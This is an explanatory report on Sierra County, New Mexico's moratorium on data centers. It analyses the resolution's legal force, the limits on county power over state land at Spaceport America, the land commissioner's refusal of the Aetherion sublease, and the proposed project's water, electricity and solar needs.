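The word "any" does not match the title, which refers to "large-scale" data centers, probably because the commissioners kept the agenda item's title when they added the moratorium. The mismatch could matter for a project like Bak's. Its two 5-megawatt buildings are far from hyperscale, so a lawyer could argue that they are not large-scale either. Courts usually give a document's operative words more weight than its title, so "any" would probably prevail.

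The commissioners did not define a data center, so the word "any," read literally, could extend the moratorium to a hospital's server room or a telephone company's equipment building. Santa Fe County addressed this problem by setting a one-megawatt threshold.

The Sierra County Citizen reported that Hopkins moved to block data centers "on private land". The adopted text has no such limit and covers the whole county. The Citizen does not describe Jones's concerns about the wording.

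The resolution also gives no end date. If it took effect the day the board passed it, the eighteen-month moratorium ends on January 21, 2028. The resolution includes no procedure for exceptions or extensions, though the commissioners could presumably change or repeal it with another vote. It sets no penalty either, which makes sense if it restrains only the county.

The phrase "to the extent permitted by law" protects the county from the charge that it claimed powers it doesn't have, but the commissioners did not say how far their powers go. If a developer filed an application that state law required the county to process, staff would have to work out whether the moratorium applied.

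### The studies

The board wants studies of ten subjects:

- water consumption
- electrical demand
- groundwater sustainability
- effects on farming and ranching
- environmental effects
- infrastructure capacity
- emergency services
- alternative cooling technologies
- economic effects
- compatibility with the county's rural character and long-term plans

The resolution lets the county "conduct or obtain" studies, so it could rely on work by consultants, universities or other governments. The county is then to consider whether it needs more ordinances, regulations or policies.

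The commissioners did not put anyone in charge of the studies, set a budget or give a deadline. The county also has no planning commission to do the work. Ordinance 22-005 (Sierra County, 2022) disbanded the seven-member commission, which the county had struggled to staff for 13 years, and gave its duties to county employees. Those duties were mainly to review proposals for dividing up land. Measuring how much water an aquifer can supply is different work, and a county this small would probably have to hire someone to do it.

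The news reports on the moratorium through early September 2026 mention no study that the county had begun or paid for. By early December, a quarter of the 18-month moratorium had passed.

### Why a resolution is weaker than an ordinance

The commissioners cited two state laws as the source of their authority. One, section 4-38-1, provides only that a board of commissioners exercises a county's powers. The other, section 4-37-1, is much broader and gives counties, within certain limits, the same powers as municipalities, including the power to protect health and safety and promote prosperity.

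However, the commissioners left out the last sentence of that section. It allows commissioners to "make and publish any ordinance to discharge these powers", according to the text on NMOneSource, the state's official online collection of laws. The board therefore passed a resolution under a law that names ordinances as the way to use these powers.

In 1981, a legislator asked New Mexico's attorney general whether a county could use a resolution to punish people whose cattle grazed on open range. Bingaman and Cooper (1981) answered in *Opinion No. 81-26* that it could not. They described a resolution as a statement of policy about how a government operates and wrote that it "does not have the force of law". An attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts, and this one was about criminal penalties, which Sierra County has not tried to impose. But the office took the same view in a 2007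 letter, which cites a New Mexico case from 1926 (NMOneSource, *Soil and Water Conservation District's Authority to Levy*, 2007).

The county could still argue that a resolution is enough. Under Justia's *2024 New Mexico Statutes* (2024), municipalities may use "ordinances or resolutions" to protect health and safety, and counties have the powers of municipalities. If those powers include the choice of method, Sierra County could act by resolution too. But the same statute provides for prosecution only to enforce ordinances, so even then the county would have no obvious way to punish a developer who ignored the resolution.

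The differences in procedure are considerable:

| | County ordinance | Resolution 2026-51 |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper notice | Title and summary at least two weeks before the vote | None for the moratorium, which the board added at the meeting |
| Vote | A majority of all commissioners, with each vote on record | Unanimous |
| Start | 30 days after the clerk records it, or at once if the board declares a need | No start date; presumably July 21, 2026 |
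| Usual maximum penalty | A $300 fine, 90 days in jail or both | None |

A board can skip the newspaper notice if it declares an emergency that puts the public in immediate danger. The Sierra County commissioners did not declare one, so they could not have adopted the moratorium as a valid ordinance on July 21. The county also could not save the resolution later by arguing that it was effectively an ordinance, because lack of published notice is a complete defense to a prosecution. Justia's *2021 New Mexico Statutes* (2021) also cites a 1964 attorney general's opinion that an ordinance is void if the government fails to publish it.

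The commissioners could have ordered the newspaper notice that day, passed an ordinance in August and had it in force by September. The 2022 board, which included Paxon, followed the ordinary procedure when it disbanded the planning commission. It "ordained" the change, told the clerk to record it and allowed 30 days before it took effect. The 2026 board did not settle whether the county needed an ordinance.

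The resolution can still bind the county itself. The News-Bulletin, a newspaper in central New Mexico, quotes advice from the New Mexico Municipal League that a resolution lacks the force of law over the public. But if a governing body uses one to set rules for itself, the league advises treating those rules as law until the body rescinds them. This advice is for cities and towns, but the reasoning applies equally well to a county. It also fits the moratorium's wording, since only the county's own officials can give or refuse "approval or support."

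An ordinance would have been stronger but would also have given a developer more to challenge in court. In 2013, commissioners in Mora County, in northern New Mexico, used one to ban oil and gas extraction. The energy company SWEPI, which held a lease from the state, sued, and a federal court threw out the ordinance in January 2015, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Swepi, LP v. Mora County, N.M* (2015). The court found that state law left counties some role in oil and gas but that a complete ban on production conflicted with it, according to a summary by AgriLife, the extension service of Texas A&M University. A temporary pause on data centers is much milder, but a county that tried to ban them permanently could expect a similar challenge.

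### What the county can still refuse

A data center may need very little approval from Sierra County, in which case the county's refusal to approve one would have little effect.

Local governments usually use zoning to decide what people can build and where. A 1994 attorney general's opinion published by NMOneSource confirms that New Mexico counties have the power to zone. In its comprehensive plan, written in 2017, Sierra County (2018) lists rules on subdivisions, floodplains, manufactured housing, waste disposal and economic development, but states that it has no zoning ordinance. The commissioners did not cite a zoning ordinance in 2026, so the county probably still had none.

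The county doesn't issue building permits either. Builders outside the towns apply to the state's Construction Industries Division, according to *County Building Permits*, a commercial guide. Water rights come from the state engineer. A company that bought a suitable piece of private land might therefore be able to build a data center without the commissioners' approval.

But most developers of a large project would want something from the county, and the moratorium tells officials to refuse. There are several possibilities:

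- **Subdivision approval.** A developer who wanted to split up a ranch and buy or lease only part of it might need the county to approve the division. One who bought an existing parcel whole would not.
- **Floodplain permits.** The county's floodplain ordinance could apply to construction in a flood zone, which a developer could avoid by choosing a different site.
- **Roads.** State law gives commissioners the power to lay out, alter or close county roads. A developer who needed a wider road for heavy equipment would have to ask them.
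- **Industrial revenue bonds.** A New Mexico county can issue these bonds on behalf of a company, which repays them. The arrangement can exempt the project from most property tax, so for an expensive data center this may be the most valuable help a county can offer.
- **Economic development aid.** Under a state law called the Local Economic Development Act, a county can pass an ordinance to put public money or property into a private project. Sierra County passed one for SpinLaunch, the company with the giant centrifuge at the spaceport. Sierra County's *Commission Meeting Packet* (2023) includes a draft ordinance to repeal it.

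The SpinLaunch ordinance is a useful precedent because it involved a tenant of the spaceport. The county can refuse this kind of help to a company on state land even if it cannot regulate what the company builds there.

The moratorium also does not apply inside the county's incorporated towns. County ordinances have no effect there, except for a narrow provision on solar assessments, and a resolution is unlikely to reach further than an ordinance. Truth or Consequences, Elephant Butte and the village of Williamsburg could each approve a data center within their own limits, although the county could still withhold bonds or road work. These municipalities cover less than 1% of the county's land. About a quarter of the county is private land outside them, and nearly all the rest belongs to the federal or state government.

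The moratorium's largest effect so far has come through the state land commissioner, Garcia Richard, whom the county does not control. The day after the vote, Bowling reported that the State Land Office was reviewing the moratorium and needed to talk to county and spaceport leaders about what it meant for the project. In September, Bowling reported that Garcia Richard would not approve Aetherion's data center while the moratorium remained in effect. She had the power to refuse the project without a county resolution, but by tying her refusal to the moratorium, she gave the county commissioners' policy statement a practical force that it lacked on its own.

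### The notice for the July 21 vote

An opponent of the moratorium could argue that the commissioners broke the state's Open Meetings Act. The act requires a public body to post an agenda listing specific items of business at least 72 hours before a regular meeting. Except in an emergency, the body can act only on those items. Sierra County's agenda listed a resolution "opposing" large-scale data centers. A landowner who read it might have stayed home, thinking the commissioners would only express an opinion, and then learned that they had voted to stop approving data centers for 18 months. Bowling, who covered the vote, called it a "surprise amendment".

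The county could reply that data centers were on the agenda and that commissioners must be free to amend a proposal after hearing from the public, since a hearing would otherwise have little purpose. It also has some evidence that people at the meeting knew what the board was considering. Stephens argued against a moratorium before the vote, and the Citizen reported that Hopkins's original motion already mentioned studying one. But this evidence doesn't cover anyone who read the agenda and decided there was no need to come.

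Both arguments are plausible, and the outcome would depend on how specific a judge thought the agenda had to be. The county would start with an advantage because the act requires courts to presume that a public body met properly. A resident who wanted to sue would first have to complain to the county in writing and give it 15 days to respond.

The commissioners could use that time to put the moratorium on a new agenda and vote again. They passed it unanimously the first time, so a challenger who won on this point might gain only a short delay. A second vote would also let the commissioners fix the title and define a data center.

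### Whether a pause takes property

A landowner could also claim compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far.

The leading case on moratoriums is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2002. A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The owners argued that a government that bars all use of land, even temporarily, automatically owes compensation. The court rejected this argument 6–3. It reasoned that land keeps some of its value if the owner can build later, and that automatic payments would push officials to rush their decisions or give up planning.

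Owners can still win under that ruling, but only if they show that a particular moratorium is unfair to them. Courts look at how much money the owner lost, whether the owner invested with a reasonable expectation of being able to build, and what kind of action the government took. The Supreme Court also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

Sierra County's pause is longer than a year, but only a little more than half as long as the one at Lake Tahoe. The county would have trouble defending it if the commissioners did none of the studies they used to justify it. But a landowner who challenged it would have a more basic problem, because the resolution restricts so little. The owner can still ranch the land, sell it or build anything other than a data center, and may even be able to build a data center without the county's permission. To have much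 of a claim, the owner would need to show that the county refused something the project required.

New Mexico's courts have upheld a county's use of a much longer moratorium, although on different grounds. In 1996 Santa Fe County, facing a water emergency around Eldorado, stopped accepting or acting on applications for new subdivisions there. Joseph Miller bought land in the area in 2003 and wanted to build 50 homes, relying on an approval the county gave a previous owner in 1986. The county refused. In *Miller v. Board of Cnty. Comm'rs* (Kennedy, 2008), the state's Court of Appeals held that Miller had to obey the moratorium because he had no "vested right" to build.

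To have a vested right, a developer needs written approval for a project and must have made a substantial and reasonable change of position because of it, usually by spending money. Buying the land is not enough. Miller testified that county officials had assured him the old approval was still valid, but the court found that he could not reasonably rely on it. He knew when he bought the land that nobody had met the approval's conditions, and his purchase contract mentioned the moratorium.

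The case was not about compensation, and it does not settle what a resolution can do, because Santa Fe County had acted by ordinance. But it would be a serious obstacle to any claim by Bak that his talks since 2021 had given him the right to build. As of the July vote he had no lease, and there is no sign that the county had ever approved anything for him.

A developer with more money at stake has already sued in federal court over a data center moratorium in Hill County, Texas. The county's commissioners adopted the moratorium by three votes to two on May 12, 2026, and the developer sued 15 days later. In *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company says it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on rights to buy over 800 acres and on permission to build a 1,235-megawatt data center. It objects that Hill County "categorically bars" construction from starting, which Sierra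 County's resolution does not do.

No lawsuit against Sierra County's moratorium had been reported through early September. Bak, the only developer known to have had a plan there, would be unlikely to sue. He had no reported private land in the county for the moratorium to affect, and the site he wanted belonged to the state.

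## Does the moratorium apply to Spaceport America?

The county commissioners passed the moratorium because of a proposal at the spaceport, but they wrote in it that the county "possesses no regulatory authority" over development there. Six weeks later, the state land commissioner, Garcia Richard, announced that the moratorium applied to the spaceport.

The county was probably right about its own powers, because New Mexico's courts have held that local governments cannot zone state property. Garcia Richard stopped the data center by using her power as the spaceport's landlord, which she could have done even if the county had not acted.

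### What the county claimed

Sierra County says in the resolution that it lacks authority over Spaceport America because the New Mexico Spaceport Authority owns and runs it under state law. The commissioners claimed only "the right and the responsibility" to express residents' concerns about projects there. They encouraged state agencies to favor development that suited the county's natural resources.

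Yet the moratorium has no exception for the spaceport. The two passages are compatible if the moratorium restrains only the county's own officials, who can refuse to help a project even if they have no authority over the land. In that narrow sense the moratorium applies to the spaceport, but it doesn't stop the Spaceport Authority from leasing out the land or a tenant from building on it.

Paxon, however, said the Spaceport Authority would need the county commission's approval for a data center, according to the Sierra County Citizen. The newspaper does not report him citing a law for this, and he had voted for a resolution that says nearly the opposite. He may have meant that a developer would want the county's help with roads or financing, but unlike a required permit, that help is optional.

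The Sierra County Citizen said that the moratorium would not prevent a data center at the spaceport. The paper was probably right that the county could not block construction on state land, although the adopted text is not limited to private land. Its later story on the closed August meeting said that a small data center on state land would still need approval from the county commission, the State Land Office and the Spaceport Authority. The latter two do have to agree to a sublease, but it is doubtful that the county's approval is required.

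The Spaceport Authority took no public position on this question in July. Hurley's statement on the day of the vote was about whether the authority had signed anything with Green Data.

### Can a county regulate state land?

The leading New Mexico case is *City of Santa Fe v. Armijo* (1981). The city and six neighborhood associations sued Alex Armijo, then the Commissioner of Public Lands, to stop him from keeping an oil field pumping rig outside the State Land Office's building. They said the rig violated the zoning ordinance for Santa Fe's historic district. Armijo appealed to the Supreme Court of New Mexico and won.

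The legal notes in *2019 New Mexico Statutes* (2019) draw two rules from the decision. First, local zoning does not bind a state governmental body. Second, a city can zone state property only if a state statute gives it that power, and courts should resolve any reasonable doubt against the city.

Both rules work against Sierra County. New Mexico counties have broadly the same powers as municipalities, so Sierra County is unlikely to have a power that Santa Fe lacked. A court that resolved doubts against local government would probably want a more specific law than the general ones the commissioners cited. Santa Fe also had a zoning ordinance to enforce, while Sierra County apparently has none.

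One justice agreed with the result in *City of Santa Fe v. Armijo* but thought Santa Fe lost for a different reason, which was that its ordinance was too old. The city had enacted its zoning rules in 1957, under a law that did not apply to state land, and had only recodified them in 1973. The Legislature had meanwhile given municipalities broad power over all land, so in the justice's view a newly enacted ordinance would have bound the State Land Office. A county could use this argument to test its powers, but it would need a valid ordinance and would have to persuade a court to follow the concurrence over the majority.

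A better argument for the county might be that Aetherion is a private company that would run a business on leased land, whereas Armijo was a state official using the grounds of a state building. Under a rule sometimes called modified immunity, a government loses its protection from local zoning when the land serves a private purpose.

New Mexico's Court of Appeals has declined to read that rule into *Armijo*. In a dispute over a sign, the court understood *Armijo* to mean that the state is immune from any municipal regulation. In another case, closer to the spaceport's situation, a company had put up a cell phone tower on state highway land beside Interstate 25. The local government argued that its zoning should apply because a business, not the state, was breaking the rules. The state's highway department supported the company, and the trial court dismissed the case.

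The federal ruling against Mora County's oil and gas ban supports the same conclusion, because SWEPI held its lease from the state. However, the ruling also relied on a conflict with state oil and gas law, which would not help a data center company.

None of these cases involved a temporary pause, and Sierra County could argue that a pause is less intrusive than zoning. That would be a reason to think the moratorium fair, but if a county has no power to regulate state land, it cannot do so even for 18 months.

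### The letter of September 3

In a September 3 letter, Garcia Richard wrote that she "will not be approving any data centers," including the proposed Aetherion sublease. Bowling also quoted her as saying that, in her office's view, "the County's moratorium is applicable to proposed activities at Spaceport America".

She was acting as a landlord when she refused to approve the sublease, but her statement about the moratorium was a legal opinion. The opinion was surprising because it implied that Sierra County had more authority than the commissioners had claimed, and because her own office had established in 1981 that local zoning did not bind it.

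Garcia Richard may have been thinking of the spaceport's contracts. In a statement for Project Consequences, Sulome Anderson said the State Land Office had made clear that "the contractual requirements matter". Anderson did not specify the requirements, but her remark suggests the letter relied on lease terms as well as the moratorium. That would make Garcia Richard's position easier to defend, because a tenant can agree by contract to obey rules that a county could not impose on it.

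### What the spaceport's leases require

The Spaceport Authority holds the whole site under one state lease, which *N.M. Admin. Code § 18.61.3.7* (2023) identifies as Business Lease No. BL-1729. The authority makes its own agreements with tenants. The rocket company UP Aerospace signed one in November 2016, and a redacted version became public as the New Mexico Spaceport Authority's *Spaceport America Lease Agreement* (2018).

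UP Aerospace's lease requires it to obey all "Applicable Laws" while it is a tenant. The definition includes local laws, ordinances, "policies" and "determinations", so it is broad enough to include a county resolution. But it covers only rules "applicable to the Spaceport and this Lease", so the clause doesn't settle whether the moratorium applies to the spaceport. If the county has no power over the land, its moratorium is not an applicable law, and the clause doesn't require UP Aerospace to obey it.

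The authority used slightly different wording for EXOS, a Texas company that wanted to launch and test rockets at the spaceport. The New Mexico Spaceport Authority's *Agreement* (2018), which dates from 2016, is also limited to rules that apply to the spaceport, but it leaves "policies" out of the list, which makes it a weaker basis for enforcing a resolution. Aetherion had not signed a lease by the July vote, so it had not accepted either version.

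The New Mexico State Land Office's leasing rule offers a better way to make a county's policy binding. It allows the commissioner to restrict how a tenant uses trust land, including by adopting restrictions from "local land use rules". For some planning and development leases, the commissioner can also require the tenant to get local government approval before building. If BL-1729 contains a term like this, Garcia Richard could be right that the moratorium applies, but it would apply as part of the state's contract, and the state would enforce it. Even without such a term, she could approve a new sublease on the condition that the tenant wait for the moratorium to end.

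Other terms in the 2016 agreements would have been obstacles to a data center regardless of what the county did. EXOS could use its site for an aerospace business and "for no other purposes whatsoever". UP Aerospace may not do anything inconsistent with the 2008 federal environmental study, which the spaceport already needed to update. The authority would have had to negotiate different terms for Aetherion, and Garcia Richard would have had to accept them.

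### Why the landlord's refusal is stronger

The authority's agreement with UP Aerospace could not take effect until the land commissioner had approved the lease and the company's plans for the land, including what it would build. The commissioner must also approve any amendment and any sublease by UP Aerospace. Under the EXOS agreement, rent could not begin until the commissioner had approved the lease of the ground. New Mexico built the spaceport for companies like these, so if they needed the commissioner's consent, Aetherion almost certainly did too.

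The UP Aerospace agreement is also evidence against Paxon's claim about county approval. In it, the authority stated that the land commissioner's approval was the only government approval it needed to sign the lease and carry it out. UP Aerospace might still have needed its own permits, but the authority evidently did not believe it had to ask the county commission before taking a tenant.

Under the leasing rule, Aetherion would need the land commissioner's approval for two separate things:

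- **The sublease.** The authority, as the state's tenant, has to submit the application under oath, so Bak could not get around the authority by applying himself.
- **The buildings and equipment.** Nobody may put improvements on trust land without the commissioner's prior approval, and the commissioner "shall not be obligated to approve any improvements". A company that somehow obtained a valid sublease could still find itself paying rent on 50 acres of empty desert.

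Every state business lease automatically includes the land office rules in force when the lease was issued. The leasing rule took effect in 2001, before the spaceport's lease began in 2007. The office amended the sections on subleases and improvements in 2019, so some details may have been different in 2007. But the 2016 agreements show that the authority already needed the commissioner's consent.

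Garcia Richard had used her control of state land against another data center project that summer. In a letter dated July 14, a week before Sierra County's vote, she refused to let the pipeline company Energy Transfer run about 0.6 miles of a natural gas pipeline for Project Jupiter through state land. According to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026), the company had applied for two rights-of-way and a business lease. She had turned it down in March, and the company had asked her to reconsider.

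*New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (Bowling, 2026) reports that she blocked the pipeline because it would benefit Project Jupiter's investors and do nothing for state lands. This reason is stronger than the one she gave in September, because her job is to manage trust land for its beneficiaries, not to enforce a county's policy.

Aetherion or the authority could use this difference to argue that she had treated a moratorium with no force on state land as if it were binding, when she should have asked whether the sublease was good for the trust. They could add that a new tenant might bring in rent. But the leasing rule gives her wide discretion, and a court that agreed with them might only tell her to decide again. She could then refuse because of the water supply, the company's lack of experience or the environmental study.

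The authority seemed unlikely to try, since McLaughlin had already accepted the decision. Bowling reported that he called the State Land Office and the county "partners" and said the spaceport wanted to do what was best for the county, the state and its customers. He did not say whether he agreed with Garcia Richard's reading of the moratorium. The authority needs her approval for other tenants, so it had good reason not to dispute her decision.

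### How long the refusal could last

Garcia Richard's statement that she would not approve "any data centers" had no time limit. But the summary above the Organ Mountain News version of Bowling's story says she will not approve Aetherion's project while the county's moratorium remains in effect. McLaughlin seems to have understood her refusal as temporary, since he left open the possibility of working with Bak once any applicable moratorium expired.

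If Garcia Richard's refusal depends on the moratorium, the county commissioners could remove the obstacle by repealing their resolution or letting it expire in January 2028. If she objects to data centers on trust land in general, nothing the county does will change her answer.

In either case, the refusal depends on who is land commissioner. The current commissioner's term ends at the end of 2026, and her successor could approve the sublease while the county's moratorium is still in effect. If the courts followed *Armijo*, the county would then have no obvious way to stop the project. The requirement for the commissioner's consent is therefore a much stronger barrier than the moratorium.

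Anderson was more confident, saying that the letter "closes the loophole that some apparently hoped existed" at the spaceport and that a developer could not "evade the community" by choosing state land. This was true of Aetherion's proposal in September. But the loophole is the general rule that local governments cannot regulate state land, which a land commissioner's letter cannot change.

Either of two changes would give the county more lasting protection. The Legislature could pass a statute that clearly gives counties power over private development on state land, the kind of permission the court found missing in *Armijo*. Or the State Land Office and the Spaceport Authority could amend their lease to require the county's approval for certain projects. Paxon's claim that the authority needed the commission's approval would then be correct.

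## How much water and electricity would the proposed data center use?

If the spaceport data center worked as its developer described, it would use roughly as much electricity as all the homes in Sierra County but very little water. Solar panels covering the whole 50-acre site could generate about a third of that electricity. The low water use depends on closed-loop cooling. With evaporative cooling, the same computers would need about 128 acre-feet of water a year.

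The public account of the closed August meeting gives no yearly totals. The totals below are independent calculations, based on the developer's figures, that assume both 5-megawatt buildings run at full power all year. A test facility might run at less than full power, so actual use could be lower.

### How short of water is the county?

On July 21, the day of the vote, Elephant Butte Reservoir was 1.8% full, down from 12.8% in late April, according to Western Water's *Elephant Butte Reservoir drops to just 1.4% full* (2026). Within a week it had fallen to 1.4%. It had not been so low since 1971, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Elephant Butte Reservoir Runs Low* (2026).

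The causes were a third dry year in a row, one of the smallest snowpacks on record and the earliest snowmelt (Bureau of Reclamation, *Consecutive years of extreme drought and earliest snowmelt on record*, 2026). Farmers who irrigate from the Rio Grande received four inches of river water per acre for the whole season (National Weather Service, 2026).

The reservoir has since partly recovered, from about 27,500 acre-feet in late August to 285,000 (14.4% of capacity) on November 26, according to Water Data for Texas' *Elephant Butte Lake* (2026). Irrigation releases stopped after July 28, which let it begin to refill.

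The data center would probably not have drawn water from the lake, although the residents who pointed to it were right about the drought. The spaceport is in a separate desert basin to the east. The lake stores water for irrigation and for part of El Paso's supply, and a 1938 compact divides the river among Colorado, New Mexico and Texas.

Groundwater is more relevant, but there is less evidence about it. Near Las Cruces, the water table is falling by more than a foot or two a year, a New Mexico State University engineer told WNYC. *New Mexico is in a historic drought* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the state expects to have 25% less water in its rivers and aquifers within 50 years. Neither figure describes the aquifer under the spaceport. The county could start with *Hydrogeology of central Jornada del Muerto* (Newton, Kludt and colleagues, 2015), a state study that the Spaceport Authority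 helped fund, although it mainly examined historical travel along a colonial road through the basin.

Commissioner Jones gave no figures for his claim that the spaceport was short of water. The spaceport has a reverse-osmosis plant, which forces water through a membrane to remove salts, so the local water may be of poor quality. The spaceport had applied for a state permit to discharge the plant's wastewater, according to the New Mexico Environment Department's *Public Involvement Plan* (2024). The department estimated that nine people lived within four miles. A data center that used a lot of water would therefore compete for it mainly with the spaceport and ranchers, at least at first.

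Spaceport America has also been spending about $2.4 million to extend a road and water lines near its runway. The new lines make it easier to deliver water but don't add to the supply.

### Can the local grid supply 10 megawatts?

The spaceport gets its electricity from Sierra Electric Cooperative, a small customer-owned utility. In 2009 the cooperative agreed to build a substation and a six-mile line to connect the site, according to Spaceport Earth's *Spaceport signs electric agreement* (2009). The announcement does not include the capacity of either.

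The cooperative belongs to Tri-State, a wholesaler that supplies rural utilities in four states. The combined peak demand of Tri-State's members ranged from about 2,450 to 3,030 megawatts between 2023 and 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A 10-megawatt data center would add less than half a percent to that peak.

The data center would be a much bigger customer locally. The Sierra County Citizen equated 5 megawatts with the use of 2,500 to 5,000 homes, so two 5-megawatt buildings would use as much as 5,000 to 10,000 homes. Sierra County has about 5,700 households, assuming two people in each. The wholesaler could probably supply the power easily, but a line that the cooperative built for a launch site might not be able to carry it.

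Tri-State has proposed a tariff that would require large customers to put up security and commit to a minimum term, so that other members don't pay for equipment a data center abandons. The tariff would apply only above 45 megawatts, according to *Power company eyes data center boom, seeks load charges*. The pilot would fall below that threshold, so Sierra Electric would have to negotiate its own protection against such costs. Bak's unfinished projects in Illinois would give it good reason to do so.

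### Cooling water, with and without evaporation

The largest plausible water use comes from assuming that the computers rely on evaporative cooling. A common industry average is 1.8 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour the computers use:

- 10 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, or 87.6 million kilowatt-hours
- 87.6 million kilowatt-hours × 1.8 liters = about 158 million liters
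- 158 million liters = about 41.7 million gallons, or 128 acre-feet

A data center's water use varies a lot with climate and equipment. Latitude Media cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100-megawatt data center in the United States uses about 2 million liters a day. At that rate, a 10-megawatt data center would use about 59 acre-feet a year.

The developer proposed a closed loop instead, which would take about 15,000 gallons to fill. The Citizen's wording leaves it unclear whether this was for one building or both, so the total could be 30,000 gallons. Nobody said how much water the regular top-ups would take. If the system lost a tenth of its liquid every year, which would be a lot for sealed pipes, operators would need to add 1,500 to 3,000 gallons a year.

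By Iron County, Utah's measure of household water use, 15,000 gallons would last a household five to seven weeks, not about a year as the Citizen wrote. In answers to questions about a data center there, the county equates an acre-foot with the yearly use of two or three suburban households, or about 109,000 to 163,000 gallons each. The newspaper's comparison therefore made the cooling system's water use seem seven to eleven times higher than the developer's figure implied.

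Because cooling would take so little water, the water used by employees and construction matters more. The Iron County answers allow 12.75 acre-feet a year for about 670 employees, or roughly 6,200 gallons per person. At that rate, three workers at the spaceport would use more water in a year than one 15,000-gallon fill of the cooling system. Construction in Iron County would take another 10 to 20 acre-feet a year. Even 1% of that would be 33,000 to 65,000 gallons, more than the spaceport's cooling system would hold. Even if Hurley's one-fill claim is almost right about cooling, it could leave out most of the water the project would use.

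Disposal of the old fluid, which contains traces of metal and lead, is a more reasonable worry than supply. Heatmap reported that the utility board in Cheyenne, Wyoming, investigated a potentially lethal bacterium in its wastewater system, and that a Meta data center came under suspicion. The Cheyenne case does not mean the spaceport's fluid would be dangerous, but the developer would need somewhere to take it, and the Citizen's account of the meeting mentions no disposal plan.

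A closed loop also uses electricity. The liquid carries heat from the computers to the outside of the building, where fans blow air across the pipes. This works well while the air is much cooler than the liquid, but on a hot afternoon operators may have to run compressors, as an air conditioner does. At the spaceport's elevation of about 4,500 feet, cool nights help, but the air is about an eighth thinner than at sea level, so fans have to move more of it.

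Evaporative cooling can cut the electricity a data center uses for cooling by as much as 75%, Matt Jore told Latitude Media. He runs AirJoule, which sells equipment that supplies water for evaporative cooling, so his figure is probably at the high end. If dry cooling added 15% to the computers' 10 megawatts, switching to evaporation would save at most 1.1 megawatts on average, or about 9,900 megawatt-hours a year, and would use up to 128 acre-feet of water. In a desert with plenty of sun and open land, dry cooling looks like the better choice.

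The developer did not say whether the 5 megawatts per building included cooling. If it did not, the electrical load would be somewhat more than 10 megawatts.

### Would 50 acres of solar panels be enough?

The Citizen's figure of 20 to 25 acres of solar panels per building is four to five acres per megawatt, which is reasonable for panels that produce 5 megawatts around noon on a clear day. Those panels alone could not run the computers, which would need 5 megawatts day and night.

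The sun is down for about half the hours in a year, so a solar farm's average output is always less than half its peak. Large solar farms in the Southwest typically average 25% to 30% of peak, a ratio called the capacity factor. The table applies both ends of that range to the developer's acreage.

| | At a 25% capacity factor | At a 30% capacity factor |
|---|---|---|
| Panels needed to average 10 megawatts | 40 megawatts | 33 megawatts |
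| Land for those panels | 160–200 acres | 133–167 acres |
| Average output if panels covered all 50 acres | 2.5–3.1 megawatts | 3.0–3.8 megawatts |

A fully solar project would need about three or four times the land the developer asked for. These estimates are low because batteries lose some of the energy they store and panels produce less in winter.

December nights last about 14 hours at the spaceport's latitude, so the batteries would have to hold at least 140 megawatt-hours to power the data center overnight. Each day without sun would require up to 240 megawatt-hours more. Spaceport America advertises 340 sunny days a year, which would leave 25 days when the computers might have to slow down or use other power.

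Bak's plan for Socorro County allowed for this problem by including five megawatts of solar panels for every megawatt of computers. At the same ratio, the spaceport project would need 50 megawatts of panels, which would cover 200 to 250 acres at four or five acres per megawatt. At that density, the 10,000 megawatts of panels that Data Center Map's directory lists for the Socorro project would cover 40,000 to 50,000 acres, but Bowling reported that Bak wanted 10,000 acres. Either the directory's figure is wrong or the plan was several times too big for its site.

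Fifty acres of panels could be enough to justify Hurley's claim in June that solar power would minimize reliance on the grid, but not enough to carry out the developer's August plan to run on solar panels and batteries. The data center would still need an average of 6 to 7.5 megawatts from Sierra Electric or another source.

More land would solve much of this, but Aetherion would have needed a larger sublease. It could also have run the computers mainly when the sun was shining. That might suit a demonstration, but a commercial tenant would be unlikely to accept leaving expensive equipment idle most of the time.

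### Can machines draw enough water from desert air?

Atmospheric water generators collect water vapor from the air in one of two ways. The simpler machines chill air until the vapor condenses, as it does on a cold glass. A speaker at the August meeting called the first generation "basically a large dehumidifier". Other machines use a material that soaks up vapor and releases it when heated. AirJoule's machine, for example, draws humid air into a chamber, closes the door, pumps out the air and uses waste heat to drive the water out of the material. A second chamber alternates with the first.

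AirJoule claims to need less than 160 watt-hours of electricity per liter of water, compared with 400 to 1,300 for the water that drips from conventional air conditioners. The developer estimated that one machine would produce 125,000 gallons a year, or about 473,000 liters. That would take at most about 76 megawatt-hours at AirJoule's claimed rate, or 190 to 615 at the rate for conventional air conditioners. Even the highest figure is under 1% of the data center's 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, so electricity would not be the obstacle to producing this water.

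Dry air would be a problem for machines that make water from air. A reader who commented on the Citizen's story compared the estimate with the rating of the WaterCube 1000, which Genesis Systems says can make more than 1,000 gallons of water a day. The reader wrote that the rating assumes a temperature of 80°F and relative humidity of 60%. Green Data may not have planned to use this model, since Genesis makes its machines in the United States and a speaker at the August meeting said Green Data's partner was Australian. But the WaterCube is a useful example of what a large machine can do.

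Under the rating conditions, water begins to condense when a machine cools the air to about 65°F. At the same temperature but 20% humidity, as on a dry desert day, the machine has to cool the air to about 35°F before any water condenses. That is barely above freezing, so ice would soon start to form on the coils. The dry air also contains only a third as much water vapor. The machines are therefore unlikely to reach their rated output at the spaceport, which lists "low humidity" among its attractions.

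A WaterCube would have to average 342 gallons a day, about a third of its rating, through both dry and wet months to make 125,000 gallons a year. If it ran only in the monsoon season, as the developer suggested, it would need 125 days at its full rating, which is longer than the monsoon usually lasts. A more realistic guess might be 100 days at half the rating, or 50,000 gallons. The 125,000-gallon estimate therefore looks too high for one machine of this size, though a larger machine or several machines could reach it.

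Even 50,000 gallons would be enough to fill both buildings' closed loops in one season and cover years of top-ups. The developer could also have trucked in 15,000 gallons in a few loads, so the machines were not essential to the cooling plan and their value would have been as a demonstration.

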